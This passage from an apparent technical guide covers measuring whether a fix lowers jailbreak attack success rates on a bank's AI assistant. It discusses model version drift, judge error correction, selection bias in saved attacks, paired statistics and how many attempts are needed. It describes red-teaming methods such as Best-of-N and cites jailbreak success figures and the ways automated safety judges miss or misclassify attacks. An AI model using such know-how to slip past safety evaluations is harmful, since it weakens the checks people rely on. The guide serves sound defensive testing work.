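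Identical output is most useful for checking the setup. Before a re-test, the team can rerun a few dozen attacks on the old target system at temperature zero and compare the responses with the stored ones. If they differ on a server that should give repeatable output, some setting has changed. The main test should still use the temperature customers get, with several attempts per attack, because a repeatable run shows only one of the many responses an attacker might receive.

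### Models that change behind a stable name

A team that calls another company's model over the internet usually can't set the batch size or the number format. It may not know which version it is testing, because the provider can assign an existing model name to a new version.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an early measure of how much such a change can affect attacks. They put 100 sensitive questions inside the same popular jailbreak and sent them to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The March version of GPT-4 directly answered 78% of the questions, and the June version answered 31%. For GPT-3.5, the rate fell only from 100% to 96%. A developer who had added a filter to a GPT-4 product that spring could easily have credited the filter with a drop that came from OpenAI's update.

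Chen and colleagues could separate the versions because OpenAI still offered both as dated snapshots. They also did the equivalent of a no-change run by asking each version of GPT-3.5 the same set of opinion questions twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, much more than the variation within either version.

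Those models are long out of date, but the problem remains. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

The first precaution is to request a dated snapshot instead of a general model name, where the provider offers one, and to log the version given in each reply. Zahran and colleagues did this when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a judge, so they could state that every reply came from the 5 March 2026 snapshot. Even with a fixed snapshot, the provider might still change its own filters, the hidden text it adds to prompts or the hardware.

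If the bank measures the baseline in March and re-tests in May, something other than the fix could change in between. The bank can also keep a copy of the unfixed assistant and send each saved attack to the fixed and unfixed versions within minutes of each other, alternating which goes first. An unannounced update would then affect both versions about equally. Repeating a small part of the test on the unfixed version every day would show roughly when an update happened.

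Providers eventually withdraw snapshots. Each provider sets its own policy on how long it keeps a snapshot and how much notice it gives before withdrawing it, and that policy can change. The team should look up the retirement date when it chooses a snapshot and schedule both the baseline and the re-test to finish before that date.

### When the old version is gone

Suppose the bank tested its assistant in March, the provider withdrew that model in June, and the bank added a filter in July. The bank can no longer measure a new baseline on the March system, but it can still make some useful claims.

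Without a baseline, the bank can still report how often the saved attacks succeed against the current assistant, because any attack that works today proves that the failure exists today, whatever happened in March. The bank can also measure its filter's effect on the new model by replaying the attacks with the filter off and then on, and comparing the success rates. That effect probably matters more to the bank than the filter's effect on a model that no customer can reach.

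The team can report the March and July rates side by side, preferably after running the current judge over the stored March responses so that a change of judge doesn't add to the difference. But it can't attribute the whole change to the filter, because the new model and any settings that nobody logged may also have affected the July rate. Part of any drop may also come from selection, because the 280 successful attacks entered the saved set after working once, as the 786 jailbreaks had.

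If the provider had made the fix inside the model, the bank couldn't switch it off. It would have only the current rate and a historical comparison, which can't show what caused any change.

### A run record

Published research is a poor guide to what a run record should contain. Zahran and colleagues looked at 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. Thirteen named the type of GPU and ten gave the temperature or said that decoding was greedy, but only seven stated a limit on response length, two gave a library version, and none gave the date in the prompt.

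The invented record below is for the bank's first run and assumes that the bank runs an open-weight model on its own server.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Run | BANK-RUN-001, 2 March 2026, 09:00 to 17:00 UTC |
| Attacks | Candidate file version 1, 1,000 attacks, with checksum |
| Model | Name, release and checksum of the weight files |
| Prompt | Chat template version 3; full rendered prompt stored for every attempt; date fixed at 2 March 2026 |
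| System prompt | Version 14, full text attached |
| Filters | Input filter 2.1 and output filter 1.8, with thresholds; log shows which one acted |
| Tools | Definitions version 6; environment restored from copy 3 before every attempt |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seed stored for every attempt, reasoning off |
| Limits | 2,048 tokens per response; unfinished responses counted separately |
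| Attempts | One per attack; network errors sent again and logged |
| Software and hardware | Server and library versions, one GPU of a named type, BF16, batch size 1 |
| Judge | Model snapshot, instructions and threshold; a person confirmed each success |
| Result | 280 of 1,000 attempts judged successful |
| Setup check | 32 attacks also run at temperature zero, with responses stored |

The record should include a full copy of anything someone could later edit, such as the system prompt, because a link to the live version may not show the version tested. With a hosted model, the bank would have to write "unknown" for the hardware, number format and batch size. That is better than a blank because a second team will then know not to expect identical text from a re-run.

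The bank can test the record by giving it to a colleague who took no part in the run, along with access to the stored files. The colleague rebuilds the system using only the record and files, then repeats the 32 attacks in the setup check. If the responses don't match, the record is probably missing a setting, which is much easier to find in March than after the model has changed.

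## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A judge's mistakes, or switching judges, can change the ASR even when the target system stays the same. In the bank's first run, a person confirmed each of the 280 successes, but nobody read the other 720 responses, so a few of those may contain an address the judge missed.

### What counts as success

Whether a verdict is right depends on the definition of success, and researchers use several. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers they took their attacks from. This is partly because some papers count any response that doesn't refuse, some require a real attempt at an answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful request. The bank might count a privacy attack as successful if the response contains any part of another customer's address. Success is harder to define for attacks that seek advice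 on committing fraud, because the team has to decide in advance whether a vague or mistaken answer counts.

Many responses mix refusal and compliance. A model may open with "I can't help with that" and then give the instructions, and a judge that reads only the opening will wrongly record the attack as failed. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a study of how open models handle harmful requests in Somali, has explicit rules for labeling mixed responses. A disclaimer followed by substantive instructions counts as compliance, while a refusal followed by harmless alternatives counts as a refusal. If the model declines but adds "general principles", the response counts as compliance only when those principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request.

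MLCommons handles mixed responses with two scores, each from 0 to 2. Legitimisation measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures how much practical help it gives. In nine of the benchmark's eleven harm categories, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. A response that condemns fraud and then explains how to commit it would score 0 for legitimisation and 2 for enablement, so it would be a violation. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, records refusal and unsafe compliance as separate labels that can both apply. If the bank of saved attacks used both labels, testers could spot a fix that only added an apology before the same harmful answer.

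### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the response for refusal phrases. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes one that looks for 20 refusal patterns in the first 1,500 characters and 11 patterns typical of instructions anywhere in the text. Such a judge needs almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text. But it can miss a refusal worded in an unfamiliar way, and an off-topic answer with no refusal phrase looks like a successful attack. The paper cautions that its screen does not establish harmful compliance.

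Fixed rules work better when a successful attack leaves a definite trace. The bank can put invented customers in its test database and search each response for their addresses, or check the simulated account for an unauthorised payment. Even then, a text search would miss an address that the assistant had encoded or spelled out letter by letter.

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) showed how unreliable the judges in early scanners could be. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models and labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand. In the worst case, garak, which relied mainly on matching strings, had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT, which used a language model as the judge, was the most reliable of the four. All four tools have changed since, so these figures apply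 only to the versions tested.

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled responses to judge new ones. It is quick and consistent but may do badly on responses unlike those in its training data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checks responses against a set list of risk categories and can miss harms outside them.

A general-purpose model with a rubric is more flexible, since a team can redefine success by rewriting the instructions, but the results depend heavily on the wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge with two sets of criteria. The set written for safety tests classified 98.33% of 120 validation examples correctly. But when the researchers used it to measure over-refusal, the judge's agreement with people was only 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under those criteria, a response counted as compliant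 even if the model refused first and then offered generic suggestions. Stricter criteria raised the agreement to 0.81. The bank should therefore have separate judge instructions for its attacks and its harmless requests.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, leaving out those with an obvious refusal phrase. By the paper's own labels, 73 of the attacks succeeded, a true success rate of 22.1%. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published accuracy, precision and recall.

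| Judge | Successes found, of 73 | False alarms, of 257 | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 62 | 54 | 35.2% |
| HarmBench, model with instructions | 59 | 53 | 33.9% |
| JailbreakRadar | 72 | 233 | 92.4% |
| JailMeter | 69 | 5 | 22.4% |

The reported attack success rate (ASR) for the same responses could range from 0% to 92%, depending on the judge. Accuracy hides some of this difference. The judge that labeled no attacks successful still had an accuracy of 77.88%, because most of the attacks had failed.

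JailMeter, the researchers' own judge, was right 97.27% of the time. It splits a response into pieces, selects those that bear on the original harmful question, and refines the selection until a score for relevance and brevity stops improving. It then judges only the selected pieces. When the researchers skipped the selection and judged the whole response, accuracy fell to 87.88%. The comparison favours JailMeter because the human labels followed the definition it was built to apply, which requires a complete answer to the harmful question. Other judges in the table were built for other definitions. The responses also came from a single model.

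A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that they often make the same ones. The study collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed with only 1,437 of those flags. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges averaged below 60%. On some types of request, they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a response, one judge was right only 17% of the time. These figures probably understate how well the judges would do on an ordinary test run, where many responses are plain refusals that the first judge would never have flagged.

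All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, but people disagree too. In the MLCommons benchmark, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Inter-rater reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimisation and 0.63 for enablement. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 responses used to check the automated judge, so any quirks in that person's judgement became part of the standard.

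### How judge errors change the ASR

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

Let *a* be the true success rate. Successful attacks make up a share *a* of all attempts, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them, which contributes TPR × a to the ASR. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper on when success rates can be compared at all, add the two parts:

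expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In an invented example, a team sends 1,000 attacks and 300 succeed, so the true attack success rate is 30%. The team's judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. It flags 270 of the 300 successes and 70 of the 700 failures, so the team reports a success rate of 34%. The team then switches to a judge with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.02, which flags 240 successes and 14 failures. The reported rate falls by 8.6 percentage points to 25.4%, although nobody has fixed anything.

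False positives matter more as a system gets safer. If a fix brought the true attack success rate down to 2%, the rate measured with the old judge would be 11.6%, and about five in six of the attacks it flagged as successful would have failed. Even if the fix stopped every attack, the measured rate would still be 10%.

Repeated attempts make this worse when a team counts an objective as achieved if any attempt is judged successful. If errors are independent and the FPR is 0.02, ten attempts per objective would produce at least one false alarm for about 18% of objectives on a perfectly safe system. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt until one works. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each objective instead of stopping at the first.

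### Correcting the rate

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. Subtracting FPR from both sides of the formula leaves ASR − FPR = a × (TPR − FPR), so:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the old judge, this gives (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), which is 30%. For the new one, it gives (0.254 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02), which is also 30%, so the apparent improvement disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test.

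A team has to estimate TPR and FPR from human-labelled responses, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes, and small samples give poor estimates. Suppose the team checks the old judge on 50 responses that people have labelled safe. It should wrongly flag about five, but by chance it might flag eight or three. Eight would put the estimated FPR at 0.16 and lower the corrected rate to 24.3%, while three would raise the corrected rate to 33.3%. The team should therefore report a range that reflects uncertainty in both the error rates and the test results.

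The correction also gets less stable as TPR and FPR get closer, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If a judge flags harmful and harmless responses almost equally often, its verdicts carry little information, and no formula can recover the missing information.

The error rates can also be wrong for the responses being judged. Maple and colleagues report that their automated judge, a group of models working in stages, missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They had tuned it to miss as few violations as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. At those rates, a system that never gave a harmful answer would have 37.9% of its responses flagged, yet the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. Putting these numbers into the correction gives an impossible true rate of about −42%.

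The error rates from the human-labelled set evidently do not apply to the benchmark's own responses. That set came from only 15 seed prompts and a different group of systems, and it may have contained more borderline cases. The false positive rate depends on how many responses are borderline, since a plain refusal is much easier to judge than a story with a harmful theme. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their unsafe-response rates as precise estimates, but they consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to one another.

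### When a fix changes how the system writes

The same judge can have different error rates before and after a fix, because the fix can change the style of the responses. Before the fix, a bank's assistant might give a one-sentence refusal when asked to help with a fraud. Afterwards, it might explain in general terms how the fraud works, warn the customer and suggest who to call. Both responses are safe, but a judge is more likely to mistake the longer one for help with the fraud.

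Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example of two equally unsafe systems, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both systems, yet on average it reports an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Overall accuracy combines two kinds of error, and the mix can differ between systems. The published figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. If these were the same assistant before and after a fix, a fix that did nothing would appear to have changed the ASR by 14 percentage points.

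Real judges have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often marked as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. That paper also notes that one defence, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content. Judges may find that text especially hard to classify, but the researchers did not test this.

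A team that corrects its results should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for the old and new systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using a single set of error rates can make a comparison less accurate, though the study used exam questions instead of attacks. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

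Separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave a range from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. For Gemma's answers, the judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only about 0.09. Fiedler got steadier results with PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate. When the judge is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at about 15 points.

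### Re-scoring saved responses

The bank can avoid most of these problems by keeping every raw response, including any tool calls, along with the verdicts. When it adopts a new judge, it can then use that version to re-score both the responses from before the fix and those from after it.

Re-scoring does not show whether the judge treats the two systems' responses differently, so people have to label a sample from each. They should read responses that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had labels only for flagged responses, and it corrected the ASR by multiplying it by the share of flags that people confirmed. This removes false alarms but leaves out every success the judge missed. In the invented example with the old judge, this correction would give 27% instead of 30%.

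Suppose the old judge flags 340 of 1,000 responses, and reviewers read a random 100 of those and a random 100 of the other 660. They find 79 real successes among the flagged responses and five among the rest. Scaling up gives 340 × 0.79 + 660 × 0.05, or about 302 successes, an estimated true rate of 30.2%. With samples of this size, the estimate could easily be off by four percentage points. The team then repeats the process for the fixed system. Reviewers should get the two systems' responses mixed together, without knowing which system wrote which. If the fix has worked well, there may be few enough flagged responses for reviewers to read them all.

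If the team keeps the labels with the responses, it can check a new judge by running it on the same responses, which, as Fiedler points out, requires no new human labels. The team should also avoid a judge from the same family as the target system, since Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* used two judges from different companies, neither of which had supplied a model under test.

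### Attempts without a usable response or verdict

An attempt that produces no meaningful output can be miscounted as a success. The phrase-matching screen in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* counts an empty output as a non-refusal, so a team that equated non-refusal with success would record a crash as a successful attack. Model-based judges can make the same mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one that flagged responses containing only a placeholder or end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

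The judge may also fail to return a verdict, because its own safety training or filters can stop it from reading harmful material. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge refused to assess 34 of 800 responses, and one of the authors labelled those by hand. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge whose filter returned empty text without an error message. The researchers retried with shorter extracts and, if the result was still empty, recorded a blocked judgement with no verdict. A judge probably refuses the most harmful responses most often, so dropping these cases without reporting them could make the target system look safer than it is.

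The bank should give each kind of incomplete attempt its own category.

| What happened | Category | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The target system's filter stopped the attack | Blocked | Count as a failed attack and name the filter |
| A network error or timeout prevented any response | Error | Send the attack again |
| The target system returned an empty reply for no known reason | Empty | Report separately, since another try would give the attack an extra chance |
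| The response reached the token limit | Unfinished | Count as a success if the harmful content is already there; otherwise report separately |
| The response is garbled or off topic | Unclear | Have a person check for harmful content |
| The judge refused or gave an unreadable verdict | No verdict | Have a person decide |

If some cases remain unresolved, the team can still calculate the lowest and highest possible ASR. Suppose that, of 1,000 attempts, 300 succeed, 660 fail and 40 have no verdict. The ASR is 30% if all 40 failed and 34% if all 40 succeeded. Leaving them out gives 31.3%, which is accurate only if the unresolved attempts succeeded at about the same rate as the rest. If a fix appears to have lowered the ASR by only two or three points, the team needs to settle those 40 cases before concluding that the fix made a difference.

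## Measuring the baseline and the change

Using the bank's first run, which gave 280 successes in 1,000 attacks, as the baseline would credit the fix with a large improvement even if it did nothing. All 280 saved successes worked before the fix, so any that failed afterwards would seem to have been repaired.

### Why saved successes stop working

The team saved those 280 attacks because each had worked once, but some had worked only by luck. To continue the invented example, suppose the 1,000 attacks fall into three groups with different success probabilities. The team knows only whether each attack succeeded, not its probability. The table shows how many attacks should succeed in the first run, and how many of those should succeed again if rerun on the same, unfixed assistant.

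| Success probability | Attacks | Successes in the first run | Successes again on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 162 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 27 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | about 189 |

Only 68% of the saved successes would work again. The other 91 would fail even though nobody had changed the assistant, and 63 of those come from the middle group. About 91 of the 720 attacks that failed the first time would succeed on a second try, so the total number of successes across all 1,000 attacks would stay at about 280. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which is unrelated to the faults that regression tests look for.

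In their study of dates in prompts, Zahran and colleagues used saved jailbreaks that had gone through the same kind of selection. They also tested 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which they had not selected by outcome. Models that don't reason before answering still answered 97% to 100% of the harmless prompts they had answered under the original date, whichever plausible date the researchers used. The contrast with the jailbreaks is suggestive at best, since a model may be more confident about harmless questions than about jailbreaks.

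Selection can also affect a whole category of tests. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that harmful fine-tuning lowered a model's score by about 18 percentage points on questions about self-interest, such as whether it would take more resources than its task needed. Partly because of this result, Kaplan chose that category for further study, wrote new questions and measured a 12-point drop. The first estimate was imprecise, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers follow up the largest effect they have seen.

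The remedy is to rerun the whole saved set on the unfixed assistant at about the same time as the re-test, and use that run as the baseline. *GRASP* (2026), a method for improving AI agents by adding skills to a library, includes a similar step. Before judging a proposed skill, it reruns the current version of the agent on a mix of earlier failures and successes, because the agent may have changed since those results were recorded. A fresh baseline addresses both that problem and selection.

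In the fresh baseline, 204 of the bank's 400 attacks succeeded: 189 of the 280 that had succeeded before and 15 of the 120 that had failed. If the team had used the original 280 successes as its baseline, it would have credited the fix with 76 extra repairs.

### Comparing each attack with itself

Suppose the fix lowers the success probability from 0.9 to 0.3 in the first group and from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second, and leaves the third at 0.02. The re-test gives 69 successes, and the ASR per attempt on the saved set falls from 51% to about 17%. The team can learn more by comparing each attack's results before and after the fix.

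| | Succeeds in the re-test | Fails in the re-test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the baseline | 53 | 151 | 204 |
| Fails in the baseline | 16 | 180 | 196 |
| Total | 69 | 331 | 400 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 167 cases that changed. If the fix had no effect, a changed case would be as likely to have gone one way as the other, so the 167 should split roughly in half. The test measures how far the split is from even:

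(151 − 16)² / (151 + 16) = 135² / 167 ≈ 109

Without a real effect, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance does not plausibly explain a value of 109. When only a few cases change, the team should use the exact version of the test, which treats each change as a coin toss. Zahran and colleagues used it when a deliberately disruptive date turned 36 of a model's answers from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right.

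The test doesn't measure the size of the improvement. To estimate it, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the difference between the two results on each question. Here, each attack scores 1 if its result changed to safe, −1 if it changed to unsafe and 0 if it stayed the same. The average is 135/400, or 33.75 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of 400, or about 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 28 to 39 points.

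If the team treated the two runs as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 3.1 points. Pairing helps because some attacks are strong against both versions and others are weak against both, and comparing the versions attack by attack removes much of that variation. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty because it needs no additional responses.

These rates describe a saved set that the team deliberately filled with successes. To estimate the rate for the original 1,000 candidates, the team can count each of the 120 sampled failures six times, since it kept one failure in six. The baseline becomes 189 + 6 × 15 = 279 successes, close to the 280 in the first run. In the re-test, 63 of the old successes and six of the old failures work, which gives 63 + 6 × 6 = 99. The ASR for the original candidates fell from about 28% to about 10%. These estimates are less precise than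 the others because the team multiplies small counts by six.

### How much results vary without a fix

In this example, the fix made no attack more likely to work, so the 16 attacks that failed in the baseline and succeeded in the re-test did so by chance and are not real regressions. Even an attack whose success probability fell from 0.3 to 0.1 has a 7% chance of failing before the fix and succeeding after it (0.7 × 0.1).

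A no-change run shows how many such reversals to expect. If the team ran the 400 attacks twice on the unfixed assistant, about 45 would change from success to failure and about 45 from failure to success. In about one in 20 such pairs of runs, the two counts would differ by 19 or more, which would look like a change of nearly five percentage points in the ASR.

Kaplan checked a test of how fine-tuning affects models' behaviour by having each of 40 model configurations answer every question twice, with no change between runs. On the self-interest questions, the two results typically differed by about three percentage points, but the differences mostly cancelled out, averaging only 0.6 points across all 40. By chance, about two of the 40 confidence intervals for each type of question should exclude zero. Two did so for self-interest, one for accepting human oversight and none for harmful requests.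 A team that finds many more differences than chance predicts should look for a setting that changed between the runs.

Most of the variation came from the models; the automated judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in comparisons. When Kaplan scored the same 600 replies a second time, 98.5% received the same label. Adding questions would therefore have improved precision more than using a better judge. Rescoring detects inconsistent verdicts, but it would miss a mistake that the judge makes every time.

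The unmodified model's results also varied by up to about three points between server instances. A no-change run completed in one afternoon can miss this variation, which is another reason to run the baseline and re-test together.

No-change runs also help a team work out how small a change its test can detect. Kaplan defines this limit as the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The self-interest test had 30 questions in six wordings each, and its limit ranged from about 2.5 to 11 points, depending on the model and setup. For 35 harmful requests with one wording each, the limit was 11 to 23 points. The bank's no-change run has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the limit for a single replay of its 400 attacks is about 6.6 points. To halve that limit, the bank would need about four times as many attacks.

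A test that is too small can raise a false alarm as well as miss a real change. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, describes a ten-prompt test in which the refusal rate appeared to fall by ten percentage points. With ten prompts, one prompt that changes from refusal to compliance can account for that drop. The drop did not recur when the researchers used 50 prompts, although it had seemed credible because other researchers had reported that such training weakens safety.

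If the re-test shows no significant change, the team should say how large a change it could have missed. Suppose a different fix lowers the bank's ASR by one point, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains this interval, so the finding here would be "no change larger than about five points in either direction", which is more useful than "no change".

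### Repeating doubtful cases

A security team can find out whether the fix made a particular attack more dangerous by rerunning the few doubtful cases many times, although Ma and colleagues thought it intractable to treat every data point as its own regression test.

In the bank's re-test, the doubtful cases are the 16 that changed from failure to success. The team runs each one 30 more times on both the fixed and unfixed assistants. It excludes each case's two original results from the count because it used them to choose the cases, and including them would reintroduce selection bias.

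| Success probability before and after the fix | Cases among the 16 | Expected successes in 30, unfixed | Expected successes in 30, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, then 0.3 | 5 | 27 | 9 |
| 0.3, then 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.02 both times | 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

These results would show that most of the 16 attacks now work less often, and the team would have no reason to blame the fix for any of them. The extra runs take 960 attempts, while repeating all 400 cases in the same way would take 24,000.

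If a real regression had raised an attack's success probability from 0.02 to 0.3, the team might see one success in 30 on the unfixed assistant and nine in 30 on the fixed one. For an attack that the fix hadn't affected, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. But the team is checking 16 attacks, so the chance of at least one such gap could be as high as 18%. Before blaming the fix, the team should run that attack about 60 more times on each version.

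The 151 apparent repairs need checking too. Most of these attacks had a 0.9 probability of success before the fix and have a 0.3 probability now, so a single failure doesn't mean that they have stopped working. If the team replayed all 151 once more on the fixed assistant, about 38 would succeed. The team should first repeat the attacks that would do the most damage.

### How many attempts are enough

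If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in ten, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. With three attempts, the team would miss the attack 73% of the time.

The same formula gives an upper bound when every attempt fails. After n failures, the 95% upper bound is the success probability at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

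upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack never succeeds in 60 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 4.9%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bounds. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

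These calculations assume the attempts are independent, so sending one attack 299 times at temperature zero to a server that always returns the same response counts as one attempt. The bound also applies only to what the team repeated. If 299 different attacks each fail once, their average success rate is probably below 1%, but one of them could still work half the time.

A model's responses to the same attack can vary widely. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each resulting prompt from each of 20 open models. An automated judge scored each response from 0 for safe or irrelevant to 1 for fully helpful and harmful. For most prompts, all ten responses got the same score. But for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.75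 apart, and for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. A single response to a prompt in that last group could have made the attack look harmless or completely successful. The spread is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from the judge.

Angell and colleagues calculated two scores for each attack. The average over its ten responses shows how reliably the attack works, and the highest score shows how bad the worst of them was. A fix can lower the average substantially while leaving the highest score unchanged, so the bank should record both.

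*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows that five responses per prompt can give a fairly clear average failure rate but miss many of the vulnerable prompts. The researchers sent 313 harmful prompts to a small Qwen model with a basic safety instruction. With five responses per prompt, eight prompts produced at least one response that the judge scored as harmful. With 25 responses, 16 prompts did, although the share of harmful responses rose only from 1.0% to 1.3%. Without the safety instruction, the number of such prompts rose from 34 to 50, while the share of harmful responses stayed at about 6%.

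Advice to use only a few samples is usually meant for finding a model's typical response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Between 18% and 28% of prompts got different verdicts across these settings. For one Llama model, a single response matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That may be enough to find the typical response, but it could easily miss an attack that works one time in ten. The prompts were also plain requests without jailbreaks, and much of the instability came from requests about copyright.

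Repeating an attack reduces the random variation in its result, while adding attacks also reduces the chance that the sample is unusually strong or weak. In one of Miller's examples, a comparison with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Further repeats help less because the choice of questions becomes the main source of uncertainty. *Phantom Gains* likewise concludes that its refusal test needed more prompts rather than more samples of each. A team should therefore add attacks to measure the overall ASR more precisely, and repeat an attack to find out whether it still works.

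### Attacks that share an objective

McNemar's test and the confidence interval above treat the 400 attacks as 400 separate pieces of evidence. But if five of them are attempts to get another customer's address, a single change in how the assistant protects addresses may stop all five.

Miller's method puts related questions into groups, called clusters, and calculates the uncertainty from the groups. For the bank, the steps are:

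1. Find each attack's difference between the baseline and the re-test, and subtract the average difference.
2. Add up the results within each objective.
3. Square each objective's total, and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of attacks.

If attacks with the same objective tend to change together, their results add up instead of cancelling out, and the grouped standard error is larger than the ordinary one. If they are unrelated, the two are close. Miller found that the grouped standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and nearly twice the ordinary one on a maths test with the same questions in several languages.

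A quicker estimate uses the design effect, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of attacks in a group and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the bank's 400 attacks came from 80 objectives, with five attacks for each, and ρ was 0.3 for the before-and-after differences. The design effect would be 2.2, so the 400 attacks would provide about as much information as 182 independent ones. The interval for the improvement would widen from 28–39 points to about 26–42. It would still be clear that the fix had worked, but a smaller improvement might no longer look significant.

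Attacks can also share a template, so a team could group them by template instead. A cautious team calculates the interval both ways and reports the wider one. Alternatively, a team can draw whole groups at random thousands of times and see how much the result varies, as Kaplan did for questions with several wordings. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

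A team that compares several fixes also has to allow for the number of comparisons. If five fixes do nothing and the team tests each at the usual 5% level, it has about a 23% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. The same problem arises when a team tests one fix separately on every attack family and reports only the families that improved. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models and adds a correction for multiple comparisons.

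### What a clean result can prove

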